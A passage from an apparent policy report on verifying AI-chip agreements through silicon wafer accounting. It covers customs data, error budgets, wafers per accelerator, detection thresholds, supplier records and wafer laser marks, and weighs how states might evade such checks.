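Customs records offer a partly independent check because the exporting and importing countries each keep their own. At 128 grams a wafer, the 839 tonnes that China imported in January to April 2026 come to at most 1.6 million 300mm wafers a month. If Chinese fabs needed 3 million new wafers a month, as SEMI forecast, plants in China must have supplied at least 1.4 million of them, or about 45 per cent, which matches Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2025. If only three-quarters of the imported weight was 300mm wafers, 300mm imports were 1.2 million a month and plants in China supplied nearly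 60 per cent.

The accuracy of the import figure depends on how well tariff categories separate semiconductor wafers from other products. The international code for wafers, 3818.00, covers doped silicon for both solar cells and chips, along with other doped materials used in electronics. In January 2026 China introduced narrower national categories that are mainly for semiconductor silicon wafers, but Silverado warns that some trade in them still seems to be in products for other industries. Silverado also found that early 2026 was probably the lowest start to a year for imports since 2018, but this comparison relies on estimates of how much of the trade in the older, broader categories was in semiconductor wafers.

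China's exports show that the new categories may still include much besides 300mm wafers. China exported almost 1,000 tonnes in the same four months, which would be nearly 2 million wafers a month if they were all 300mm. Domestic plants must also have supplied 1.4 million a month at home, which would bring their total output to more than 3.3 million. But by August 2026 Eswin, NSIG and Hangzhou Lion were selling only about 1.7 to 2 million a month combined, and the remaining makers are smaller. Much of the exported weight must therefore have been smaller wafers or products for other industries, and the imports could include a similar mixture.

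Japan's figures have the same problem. The country exported 2,500 tonnes between January and April. The wafers that SEMI counted over those months, with April taken as a third of the second quarter, would weigh about 5,200 tonnes if they were all as thick as a 300mm wafer. Japan's exports would be 48 per cent of that. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO together had the same share of the market in 2024, but they also have plants abroad and sell many wafers inside Japan, so the Japanese figure probably includes goods that SEMI leaves out. Silverado notes that some countries do not publish trade data specific to silicon wafers.

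Prices could help separate these products. At $60 to $80 each, 300mm wafers cost roughly $470 to $630 a kilogram, while solar wafers cost at most a few tens of dollars a kilogram. A customs officer could pick out most solar shipments by dividing their value by their weight. It would be harder to separate 200mm wafers from 300mm ones this way, and a state trying to mislead inspectors could misstate the price.

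Variations in wafer thickness should mostly average out over millions of wafers, but including the packaging weight by mistake could cause a large error. A box of 25 wafers holds 3.2 kilograms of silicon, and the box itself can weigh about as much, so using gross weight could nearly double the estimated number of wafers.

Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by asking exporters for invoices, which give the number and size of the wafers. They could then compare Japan's records of sales to China with China's records of purchases from Japan. A wafer that reached China through a third country might still appear in only one set of records, or be listed under the wrong country.

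### How large the errors are

The table gives the rough size of each error over a full year. The figures for China assume that its fabs use 36 million new 300mm wafers a year and have capacity for 3.21 million a month.

| Source of error | Size in wafers a year | What would reduce it |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| World: makers missing from SEMI's data | 10–23 million | Output declared by every wafer plant, with inspections |
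| World: SEMI and TechInsights disagree on capacity | 15 million | Declarations by fabs |
| World: 300mm share is 80%, not 77% | 3 million | Shipments declared by diameter |
| World: two SEMI totals for 2025 | 0.7 million | Access to members' reports |
| China: stocks change by 30 days' use | 3.0 million | Physical counts at the start and end of the year |
| China: 10% of import weight is not 300mm wafers | 2.0 million | Exporters' invoices |
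| China: utilisation wrong by 5 points | 1.9 million | Fabs' records of starts, checked against machines |
| China: domestic share wrong by 5 points | 1.8 million | Wafer plants' records and counts of outgoing boxes |
| China: test-wafer share wrong by 3 points | 1.1 million | Test records and inspection of used wafers |
| China: two-week delivery lag, deliveries growing 10% a year | 0.1 million | Delivery dates |

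The five larger errors for China add up to 9.8 million wafers, or 27 per cent of the country's annual use. If they were honest, independent mistakes, some would cancel out, and the usual method of taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a combined error of about 4.6 million, or 13 per cent. A verifier cannot rely on that smaller figure if the state is trying to deceive it, because the state can push every number in the same direction.

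With today's public data, a verifier could show that China did not start 60 million wafers in a year but could not distinguish 32 million from 36 million, so a hidden programme would have to be very large to be detected.

Much of this error arises because outsiders must estimate numbers that companies already know. Modern fabs track every product wafer by computer, wafer makers know how many wafers of each size they have shipped, and exporters have invoices. If the companies declared these figures honestly, the errors in utilisation, diameter and import weight would almost disappear. Declarations would cost little to collect, though an inspectorate would need them from every fab, and SEMI expects more than 70 fabs in mainland China to be making chips on 300mm wafers in 2026.

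Inspectors also need to check stocks and domestic wafer output, because a state could easily misreport both. Sixty days' stock for China is about 6 million wafers, so counting it to within 1 per cent would cut the error from 3 million wafers to 60,000. The figures for test wafers would improve more slowly, because fabs often keep poor records of them.

Declarations would not reveal a wafer plant the state left off its list, or a smuggled shipment missing from both countries' customs records. More accurate figures for everything else would make such wafers easier to notice only if the state processed them in a declared fab, where wafer starts would then exceed the recorded supply. If they went straight from a hidden wafer plant to a hidden fab, the national account would still balance.

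## How large a hidden programme a wafer count could detect

Making a million AI accelerators takes roughly 33,000 to 530,000 wafers, depending on the chip and on how many of its parts the state makes in secret. Chinese fabs use about 36 million 300mm wafers a year, so a count could reliably detect a programme of that size only if its error were well under 1 per cent. In a country with a single large fab, a 1 per cent error would be small enough.

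A million chips is only a convenient benchmark. Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, but AI chips have no agreed equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) puts the largest AI training clusters of the time at about 100,000 processors.

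### Wafers per accelerator

Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

> dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the usable diameter and S is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If the outer 3 millimetres are unusable, d is 294 millimetres and the wafer holds about 62 dies.

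Epoch AI estimates that 40 to 70 per cent of these dies work, most likely 60 per cent, which leaves 37 good ones. Some of these are then lost in packaging, because a failed package also wastes the processors and memory inside it. Epoch AI puts packaging yield at 65 to 95 per cent. At 80 per cent, one wafer supplies about 15 finished accelerators, so a million accelerators need 67,000 logic wafers. The best yields in both ranges reduce this to 49,000, and the worst raise it to 124,000. A simpler accelerator with one large die would need about 33,000 wafers per million, assuming 30 good dies per wafer and no packaging losses.

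As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that Nvidia used about 280,000 of the most advanced logic wafers in 2025, or 62,000 per million chips sold. The match is partly luck, because some of those wafers went into unsold chips and some of the chips were older models with one die.

Huawei's Ascend 950 has two smaller dies, of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them from about 665 square millimetres to get better yields from SMIC. It calculates that if 70 per cent of small phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. About 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. At that yield, a million Ascend 950s would need about 52,000 logic wafers, again with 80 per cent packaging yield. *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 American Enterprise Institute paper by Fedasiuk and Torres,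 reports yields as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5nm process, which would raise the number of wafers to 91,000.

An accelerator's memory takes far more wafers than its logic. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes the stack in the newer B300 as twelve 24-gigabit memory dies on a base die. If the B200 uses the same memory dies, each of its stacks needs eight plus a base die, for a total of 72 dies per accelerator. A B300, with 288 gigabytes, uses 104.

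A memory stack covers about 11 by 11 millimetres, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) calculate that if each bonding step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks and 87 per cent of twelve-layer stacks survive. If 80 per cent of the dies work, a million B200s need about 245,000 memory wafers and a million B300s need about 370,000.

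Chinese memory probably needs more wafers per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC to supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 with faster memory, at 96 gigabytes each. Going by the wafer figures behind that estimate, this memory would take roughly 90,000 wafers. At that rate, the memory for a million 950DTs would take about 375,000 wafers, over seven times as many as their logic dies would need.

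Interposers are harder to estimate. Only about 14 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so the interposers for a million accelerators would need about 90,000 wafers. But the B200 joins its dies with small silicon bridges, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, and these use much less silicon. The table therefore gives a high figure for interposers. It assumes that Huawei's interposers are 1,500 square millimetres and rounds to the nearest ten thousand wafers.

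| Thousands of wafers per million accelerators | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Logic | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| HBM | 240 | 370 | 380 |
| Interposers, if full-size silicon | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| **Total** | **400** | **530** | **470** |

A hidden programme might need wafers only for logic chips, because a state can stockpile memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's older 910C accelerators. More than half arrived in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American export controls. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million finished processor dies from TSMC. A count of blank wafers in China would have missed all of these stacks and dies, because their wafers were processed abroad.

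A state can also use ordinary memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably does, though this slows data transfer. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory. Using that ratio and the yields assumed for the B200, the 950PR's 128 gigabytes would need about 54,000 wafers per million chips, roughly as many as its logic.

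Chips also differ in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the average Nvidia chip produced in 2026 has about four times the computing power of an H100, the Nvidia processor that began shipping in 2022, while an Ascend 950DT has about half. Matching a million of those Nvidia chips would take nearly 8 million Ascends, which need about 400,000 wafers for logic and 2.9 million for HBM. The HBM wafers alone would take nearly all of CXMT's 2025 capacity of about 3 million wafers a year. A state with weaker chips would therefore find it much harder to hide a programme of equal computing power, unless it already had the memory.

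### The detection threshold

The estimate that China needs 36 million wafers a year comes from Eswin's claim, reported by Nikkei Asia, that 1.2 million a month would meet 40 per cent of Chinese demand. This fits another of Eswin's figures. Yicai Global's *Chinese Silicon Wafer Maker Eswin Seeks USD674 Million in Star Market IPO* reports that 650,000 wafers a month was 7 per cent of the world total in 2024, which makes the world total 9.3 million a month and China's share about a third. SEMI's forecasts also give China about a third of world capacity. The 67,000 logic wafers for a million B200s are 0.19 per cent of this annual demand, and the 33,000 for single-die accelerators are 0.09 per cent.

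To detect a diversion, inspectors compare the wafers a country obtained with those it can account for. In an honest country the difference should be zero on average, but it will vary because of errors in the count. Call the typical size of that variation the standard error, σ, and suppose it follows a normal distribution. If inspectors want false alarms no more than 5 per cent of the time, they should raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds 1.645σ. To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm when a state cheats, the true diversion must be another 1.645σ above that level:

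> smallest detectable diversion ≈ 3.29 × relative error × wafers counted

With a 1 per cent error on 36 million wafers, σ is 360,000 and the threshold is about 1.18 million wafers a year.

The threshold is three times the number of advanced logic wafers that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they used roughly 400,000, or about 12 per cent of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million. The threshold is also higher than SMIC's entire advanced capacity, which Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, or 960,000 a year. China could secretly duplicate all of those SMIC lines and probably still not use enough wafers to reach the threshold.

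A hidden programme using 67,000 logic wafers would set off an alarm about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a country with no hidden programme, so the count would hardly deter anyone. If the state also made the memory and interposers in secret, using 400,000 wafers in all, the chance of an alarm would rise to about 30 per cent. To detect the logic wafers alone reliably, inspectors would need a standard error of about 20,000 wafers, the number Chinese fabs use in five hours.

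Such a programme would also need few machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical limit of one of the lithography machines that SMIC uses at 2.4 million wafer passes a year. If each wafer needs about 100 passes, three of China's several hundred machines, running at that limit, could process the 52,000 logic wafers needed for a million Ascend 950s.

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem decades ago. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, describes an estimate for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. With a 1 per cent measurement error and one inventory a year, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could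 achieve, but later dropped it. Lyman suspects that dropping it helped to conceal how poor the measurements were. An agency that counted wafers would also be tempted to base its goal on the accuracy of its count rather than on how many chips would be dangerous.

### A country with one large fab

For a state that makes no wafers and imports 600,000 a year, about enough for one large fab, the same 1 per cent error is 6,000 wafers and the threshold is about 20,000. The 67,000 logic wafers needed for a million B200-type accelerators would be easy to detect. A programme of 300,000 accelerators would be just detectable. One of 100,000 would need 6,700 logic wafers and have about a 30 per cent chance of setting off an alarm.

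A small country's count should also be more accurate, because inspectors can visit its one fab and compare its records with those of a few foreign suppliers. But a single mistake matters more, because one missed shipping container could supply a programme as large as the threshold. Twenty thousand wafers fill 800 boxes and weigh about 2.6 tonnes before packaging. The state would also need somewhere to process them, and if its only fab makes 28nm chips, it would have to build a secret advanced fab, which is far harder than hiding a container.

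An alarm might also lead to a long dispute. Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant where the amount unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the equipment and resisted cutting the equipment open. After the discrepancy became public, it took more than two years and $100 million to bring it below 10 kilograms. A fab could similarly blame unrecorded test wafers or scrap, and be just as slow to prove it.

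If inspectors closed their wafer accounts every three months, they could find a large diversion before most of the resulting chips were finished. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

### Counting fewer wafers

Inspectors in China could bring their detection threshold closer to the small country's if they could exclude most wafers by specification. The table gives the smallest detectable diversion in thousands of wafers a year. For SMIC's advanced lines, it uses the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast for 2026.

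| Wafers left to count | 0.1% error | 0.5% error | 1% error | 5% error |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| All of China's, 36 million | 118 | 592 | 1,184 | 5,922 |
| Half set aside, 18 million | 59 | 296 | 592 | 2,961 |
| 90% set aside, 3.6 million | 12 | 59 | 118 | 592 |
| SMIC's advanced lines only, 720,000 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 118 |
| Small importing state, 600,000 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 99 |

With a 1 per cent error, inspectors would have to exclude 94 per cent of China's wafers from the count to detect the 67,000 needed to make a million B200-type accelerators. This would be safe only if a hidden fab could not use any of the excluded wafers. Ordinary polished wafers probably do not meet this condition, since a fab can use them for advanced chips with some loss of yield. Even if yields fell to 13 per cent of normal, the programme would need about 520,000 wafers, less than half the smallest diversion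 that a count of all 36 million could detect.

Inspectors could also divide the total by fab, keeping a separate account for each. If 70 fabs each use about 514,000 wafers a year and inspectors know each fab's figure to within 1 per cent, the detection threshold at any one fab is about 17,000 wafers. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the error in the national total falls to 0.12 per cent and the national threshold to about 142,000. A state could still collect 67,000 wafers without reaching either threshold by taking fewer than 1,000 from each fab. The errors would cancel much less if every fab used the same flawed method to estimate its test wafers.

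### Changing the assumptions

The accuracy inspectors need depends on the size of the programme. Based on the B200 figures, the next table gives the largest standard error at which they could detect each programme with 95 per cent confidence.

| Hidden accelerators a year | Wafers | Error allowed in China | Error allowed in small state |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100,000, logic only | 6,700 | 0.006% | 0.3% |
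| 100,000, all parts | 40,000 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 1 million, logic only | 67,000 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 1 million, all parts | 400,000 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 10 million, logic only | 670,000 | 0.6% | More wafers than it imports |

A wafer count would fail to detect a million accelerators in China, and this result does not depend much on the chip or on Eswin's estimate. At the worst yields, a million B200s need 124,000 logic wafers, about a tenth of the detection threshold. If China's true demand is between 30 and 42 million wafers a year, a 1 per cent error gives a threshold of between 1 and 1.4 million wafers. Public data might give a 13 per cent error even if every mistake were honest, which would raise the threshold to about 15 million.

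Inspectors could lower the detection threshold by accepting more false alarms and a lower chance of detection. The nuclear agency's goals began in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Lyman argues that inspectors should now tolerate more false alarms in return for better detection. If they accepted a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the threshold in China would fall to about 300,000 wafers. That might deter a state that planned to make all the parts for a million accelerators, but not one that needed only the logic dies.

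Counting over more years makes a hidden programme easier to detect, but only slowly. If each year's error is independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of years, while the number of diverted wafers grows in proportion to the number of years. A secret programme in China that diverted 67,000 wafers a year would take about 310 years to reach the detection threshold.

The small country's result is less secure because it depends on the state having no wafer plant of its own, no large stockpile from before the agreement and no smuggling route. It also assumes that none of the errors are deliberate, since the factor of 3.29 allows only for random error. A state that can exaggerate its test use by 50,000 wafers without being caught can divert nearly that many more. The same deception would hardly change the threshold in China, but it would raise the small country's threshold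 from 20,000 wafers to 70,000, just enough for the logic dies of a million accelerators.

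## Supplier qualification and customer records as evidence

The 67,000 logic wafers needed for a million B200-type accelerators are too few to notice in China's national total, but a wafer maker's order book would show them as about 220 boxes a month, each with a buyer, a delivery address and a specification. Chipmakers also spend months testing a supplier's wafers before they rely on them, and the tests leave records. Inspectors who could read the order books and test records might find a hidden fab.

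### How a chipmaker approves a wafer

The industry calls this testing qualification. According to Nair and Chin (2019), in *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication*, any change to a fab's process requires it, and outsiders know little about how companies do it. For a new wafer, the usual steps are roughly these:

1. The two companies agree on a specification, which can have more than 200 parameters.
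2. The wafer maker sends samples with its own measurements. The chipmaker repeats the measurements of flatness, resistivity, oxygen, metals and particles, and checks that the two companies' instruments agree.
3. The chipmaker runs some samples through part of its process, such as the hottest furnace steps, to see whether they warp.
4. It makes trial lots of real chips. It often splits a lot between the new wafers and its current supplier's, so that both go through the same machines in the same weeks.
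5. It compares the yields and tests the finished chips for reliability. The companies that buy the chips may also have to agree to the change.
6. It approves the wafer for a particular process, from a particular plant and to a particular version of the specification. Orders then grow gradually.
7. The wafer maker gives notice before it changes anything important, such as its polysilicon supplier, and the chipmaker may repeat some of the tests.

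Some of this follows published standards. The *Supplier Quality Manual* of Qorvo, an American maker of radio chips, lists a standard for change notices and a car-industry procedure for approving parts.

Even an established wafer maker has to qualify each new plant with customers. Siltronic's spending on new plant and equipment peaked in 2023, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that its new 300mm plant in Singapore was still completing many important customer qualifications in 2025. Approval can also depend on who grew the crystal. CCMC told the Shanghai exchange that some customers sent it their own crystals to slice and polish, partly because chipmakers further down the supply chain had not yet approved the crystals CCMC grew. That work was on wafers of 200mm and smaller.

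CCMC says qualification usually takes three months to two years, and sometimes longer. NSIG says it takes one to two years for a new high-end wafer. Neither company gives a time for a specific process generation, but three months is too short for most advanced chips because a single trial lot can take that long to make.

Qualification also takes time because small differences in yield are hard to measure. If a fraction p of the chips work and the fab makes n chips on each kind of wafer, chance alone makes the two yields differ by a typical amount of

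> standard error ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose 60 per cent of chips work, each wafer holds 62 chips, and the fab counts a loss in yield as detected when it is at least twice the standard error. Detecting a loss of five percentage points would take 12 wafers of each kind, a loss of two points 77, and a loss of one point 310. Real defects cluster on particular wafers and lots, so a fab needs more wafers than this and has to repeat the trial over several lots.

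### What the files would show

Qualification and the sales that follow it leave several kinds of record with the wafer maker.

| Record | What it contains | What might look suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications and approvals | Type of wafer, plant and intended process | Leading-edge wafers for a fab that declares only older chips |
| Sample and trial orders | Wafers a fab is considering | Trials for an undeclared process |
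| Forecasts and orders | Volumes the buyer expects to need | More wafers than the fab can use |
| Delivery notes and lot certificates | Quantity, lot number, measurements, date and site | An unknown address |
| Consignment statements | Wafers taken from the supplier's stock at the fab | More use than the fab declares |
| Complaints and returns | Defects and the step that revealed them | A problem with a step the buyer does not have |

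Wafer makers can give some of these figures for a specific day. For example, CCMC told the exchange that it had orders for 626,400 wafers of 300mm on 27 June 2023. Consignment statements are especially useful because they record when a fab takes wafers out of storage, which is closer to the wafer start than delivery is. CCMC and Fuji Electric, a Japanese maker of power chips, agree on these figures every month. But consignment accounted for only 11 million yuan of CCMC's 1.56 billion yuan in revenue in 2022.

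A new buyer would stand out because few companies own a 300mm fab. If a trading company with no fab ordered 5,000 prime wafers and never asked for samples, the supplier would probably wonder what they were for. Delivery addresses are better evidence than billing addresses. In 2022, for example, Chinese customers asked CCMC to send wafers worth 19 million yuan to places outside China.

Oversized orders are harder to recognise. A fab that starts 40,000 product wafers a month buys about 48,000 new wafers if 17 per cent are for testing. Supplying the hidden programme as well would take another 5,600, raising its orders by 12 per cent. Inspectors would notice the increase if the fab were already running at full capacity. At 80 per cent of capacity, however, it would need only about 38,500 wafers a month and could divert 9,500 without ordering more than it would use at full capacity. To detect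 this, inspectors would have to compare deliveries with the fab's actual wafer starts.

The main weakness of suppliers' files is that they don't show where wafers go after delivery. A state would have little reason to give a Japanese supplier the address of a secret fab. It could have an approved fab order the wafers and then truck them to the secret one. If the secret fab copied the approved fab's process, it could use the same wafers without running its own trials. However, it would have trouble complaining about a bad batch, because the supplier would want to know which machines had processed the wafers and might ask for some back.

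### Whether qualification ties a fab to its suppliers

A commercial fab has good reasons to stay with suppliers that have already passed these tests, because a finished wafer of processors is worth so much. Qualification is much less of an obstacle for a state that wants to evade a count, so inspectors may need more than those suppliers' files.

Large chipmakers approve several suppliers in advance. TSMC's *2012 Annual Report* named five, each with several plants, that together had more than 90 per cent of the world market. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* still describes buying from multiple sources to secure supply and manage risk. A fab with three approved suppliers can move orders among them without new tests. If one supplier's deliveries fall by half, inspectors cannot tell whether the fab is making fewer chips without the other two suppliers' records.

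Wafer makers may also sell to fabs through intermediaries. A Hong Kong company founded in 2020, which CCMC calls only "Agent A", handled CCMC's sales to TSMC. These sales rose from 11 million yuan in 2021 to 257 million in 2022. The 2022 figure would represent about 557,000 wafers if all were 300mm and sold at CCMC's average price for that size. CCMC knew the final customer because Agent A worked for a commission. A distributor that buys and resells wafers may not tell the maker where they went. Until the end of 2019, a company controlled by GlobalWafers sold all the 200mm wafers from CCMC's Shanghai business and negotiated its own prices with customers. GlobalWafers later bought wafers directly from CCMC, mostly to make its own epitaxial wafers, and resold some of them to chipmakers. Inspectors would also need the reseller's records to trace such wafers.

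A secret fab could also skip most qualification tests. Commercial chipmakers run long trials partly to avoid losing one or two percentage points of yield. A state that could tolerate losing five points might learn enough in the time it takes to make one lot of 25 wafers, half of them from its old supplier for comparison. It would still risk chips failing after months of use, but it could replace them.

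China's recent experience suggests that government pressure can overcome the commercial reasons for staying with a supplier. Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that government agencies had urged SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC to use local wafers as much as possible. Customers also applied pressure. BOE, the world's largest maker of display screens, asked the companies that supply its driver chips to have them made on Chinese wafers. Most Chinese chipmakers had largely switched to local wafers within the previous year or two, though only after checking them. The pressure probably made fabs more willing to begin qualification, but it did not replace that step.

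The switch was probably easier for older chips than for advanced logic, where it is unclear how widely Chinese wafers have been approved. But an agreement on AI chips would take years to negotiate, and a state could use that time to qualify domestic wafers for its most advanced lines. Inspectors should therefore use a fab's list of approved suppliers to decide whom to ask first, and assume that the fab could use other suppliers.

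### How inspectors could get access

Governments could require wafer makers to report every delivery of 300mm wafers, with the plant, buyer, delivery site, date, quantity and broad type. The reports would have to cover samples, returns and sales to resellers, and resellers would need to report too. This would be much like the registry of semiconductor suppliers in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, with delivery addresses added.

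Audits could then test the reports. Wafer makers already admit outsiders to check quality. TSMC periodically audits each wafer supplier's quality system and has a team that inspects suppliers' plants on site or remotely. An inspector's work would be closer to that of financial auditors. For CCMC's planned listing, auditors traced sales through contracts, orders, invoices, dispatch notes, customs declarations and customers' signatures.

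CCMC's export revenue for 2022 also differed from customs data by 0.37 per cent, or 3 million yuan, after adjustment for known differences such as sales to customs-free zones. That amount would buy about 6,600 wafers at CCMC's average 300mm price, roughly the number of logic wafers needed for 100,000 B200-type accelerators. This check on one medium-sized company's exports would therefore be almost precise enough to detect a small programme.

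Customers' records were harder to match. The auditors wrote to customers that accounted for 98 per cent of CCMC's revenue, but replies covering only 33 per cent agreed with its figures at once. Replies covering another 48 per cent agreed after the auditors had explained the differences, which were mostly about timing. CCMC records a sale when the customer signs for the goods or a shipping document confirms it, while some customers record the purchase only when they receive the invoice. Inspectors would have fewer of these false alarms if they matched lot numbers instead of monthly totals.

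The matching could also be confidential. The supplier would list each delivery by lot number, quantity, date and site, and the fab would list each delivery it received. A program would scramble every entry with a secret key, compare the two scrambled lists, and reveal only the entries that appear on one and not the other. Each company should hold only part of the key, because there are few plausible quantities and dates, and anyone with the whole key could scramble every likely entry and see which ones matched.

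A fab could also give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of its records every day. The fingerprint would keep the records' contents private but reveal any later changes to them. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes similar methods for tracking silicon from raw wafer to finished device, combined with independent validation.

Fabs probably already have much of the data needed. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* argues that TSMC can almost certainly trace each AI chip, because the identifier burned into a chip typically includes its wafer lot, wafer number and position on the wafer. If the fab also recorded which supplier's lot each wafer came from, inspectors could trace a chip in a data centre back to a delivery of blank wafers. They could then ask why a chip came from a lot that no declared fab had received.

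Chip companies already share sensitive production data when it benefits them. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* describes chip designers and their manufacturers analysing data from every production step to control quality and protect designs. Companies have been slower to set up records that many of them can check. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* found that several industry groups had designed systems with third-party certificates, but that adoption was uneven because companies lacked an economic reason to use them and had not agreed on an open system. A treaty obligation could give companies a reason to adopt such a system.

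*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford University paper by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), makes the fullest case for a neutral intermediary. They examine how someone could tamper with a chip between its design and its manufacture, and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They propose several layers of checks, strictest for the chips where an attack would do most harm. Because the industry is so secretive, they want neutral third-party authorities to verify chips, using methods of sharing data that preserve privacy. They hope this system could work across borders, even between geopolitical rivals.

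The paper is about whether a chip is what it should be, not how many chips a state has made, but its arrangement would also suit wafer records. A neutral authority could match every delivery to advanced logic fabs and only a sample of deliveries to older ones. It would need less sensitive information than the authorities in the paper, because delivery notes contain nothing about a chip's design. However, the older fabs' wafers can also be used for advanced chips, with some loss of yield, so a state would do best to divert wafers from the fabs that the authority checked least.

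### Objections to opening the files

Wafer makers and their customers will object that the files contain trade secrets. A specification can give clues about a fab's process, and a fab's orders show how busy it is. NSIG withheld parts of its answers to the exchange as commercial secrets and gave its prices as an index, with 2024 set at 100. CCMC disguised the names of several customers. Inspectors do not need prices, and they can check quantities without most of the specification. They would need more of it to exclude wafers for older chips, which is the most useful way to shrink the count but also the most intrusive.

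Competition law is another difficulty. Five companies dominate the market outside China, and if each learned what the others sold to every customer, they could divide up customers or keep prices high. Reports should therefore go only to the authority, which should never pass one supplier's figures to another. SEMI already collects shipment data from competing wafer makers and publishes only the totals. A legal duty to report would also expose the companies to less legal risk than an arrangement among themselves.

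Dependence on the suppliers' home governments is harder to deal with. China might suspect Japan or Germany of altering the figures, or of using them to choose targets for export controls. A neutral authority would help with the first worry, since the fab has its own receipts and could dispute a false entry. It would help less with the second, because a government that can order its companies to report to the authority can also order them to report to itself. Any of these governments could also stop cooperating, and if Germany did, inspectors would lose Siltronic's files.

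A reporting duty could also drive customers away from the wafer makers it covers. If only foreign wafer makers had to report, a Chinese fab could avoid scrutiny by buying Chinese wafers, which are often cheaper. Morningstar already expects SUMCO to lose market share to GlobalWafers and new Chinese companies. The duty would need to apply to Chinese wafer makers from the start. Otherwise, sales would shift to them faster and go unreported.

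### When the supplier belongs to the inspected state

Comparing two sets of records works because a supplier in another country has little reason to lie for the fab. If the supplier and the fab are both Chinese, the government can tell them to leave the same delivery out of their ledgers, so even a perfect match is weak evidence. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) treats collusion as a separate threat that analysts have to examine stage by stage.

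Domestic records would still make cheating more work, because production logs, invoices, tax records and audited accounts would all have to agree, and more people would have to know about the deception. Inspectors could interview some of these people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, including for claims about chip production, but expects verification to need some participation from the monitored country.

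Some foreigners would know something about CCMC's production. CCMC's Japanese parent, Ferrotec, reduced its stake but still reports CCMC as an affiliate, so it needs some of CCMC's financial results. TSMC's policy is to audit every wafer supplier, so its staff may have seen inside CCMC's plants. They would have been checking quality rather than counting wafers, but they could probably say whether a plant's equipment was consistent with its declared capacity.

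Foreign suppliers of materials have records too. In 2022, CCMC imported 86 per cent of its semiconductor-grade polysilicon by value, and most of the polysilicon in its 300mm wafers came from Wacker. Foreign polysilicon suppliers' records have become a weaker check as Xinhua has taken over more than half of the Chinese market. CCMC also spent 90 million yuan that year on the sealed boxes that carry finished wafers, mainly from the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and Miraial and the American company Entegris. A plant that ships a million wafers a year in boxes of 25 fills 40,000 boxes, so a box maker's sales could give inspectors a rough idea of the plant's output. But a state could clean and reuse boxes or stockpile them before an agreement, and making its own boxes would be far easier than making the wafers.

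## Laser marks that identify individual wafers

Makers of 300mm wafers normally engrave a number on each one, and fabs read it throughout production. An inspectorate with a register of those numbers could ask what happened to particular wafers, instead of comparing two uncertain national totals. Chinese fabs use about 36 million 300mm wafers a year, and a register of their numbers, at 12 characters each, would take up less than half a gigabyte.

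A count of China's total wafers would probably miss the 67,000 logic wafers needed for a million B200-type accelerators. Tracing about 1,600 wafers picked at random from the year's 36 million would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 67,000, if every wafer were on the register and inspectors could find out what had happened to any of them. Both conditions are hard to meet.

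### What the mark contains

The main mark is a small pattern of dots on the back of the wafer, near the edge. Vision Systems Design's *Automated reader speeds wafer fabrication* explains that the mark sits at a set distance from the notch, a small cut in the rim that machines use to align the wafer. SEMI (2016) defines the pattern in its T7 standard, which it reapproved in 2022.

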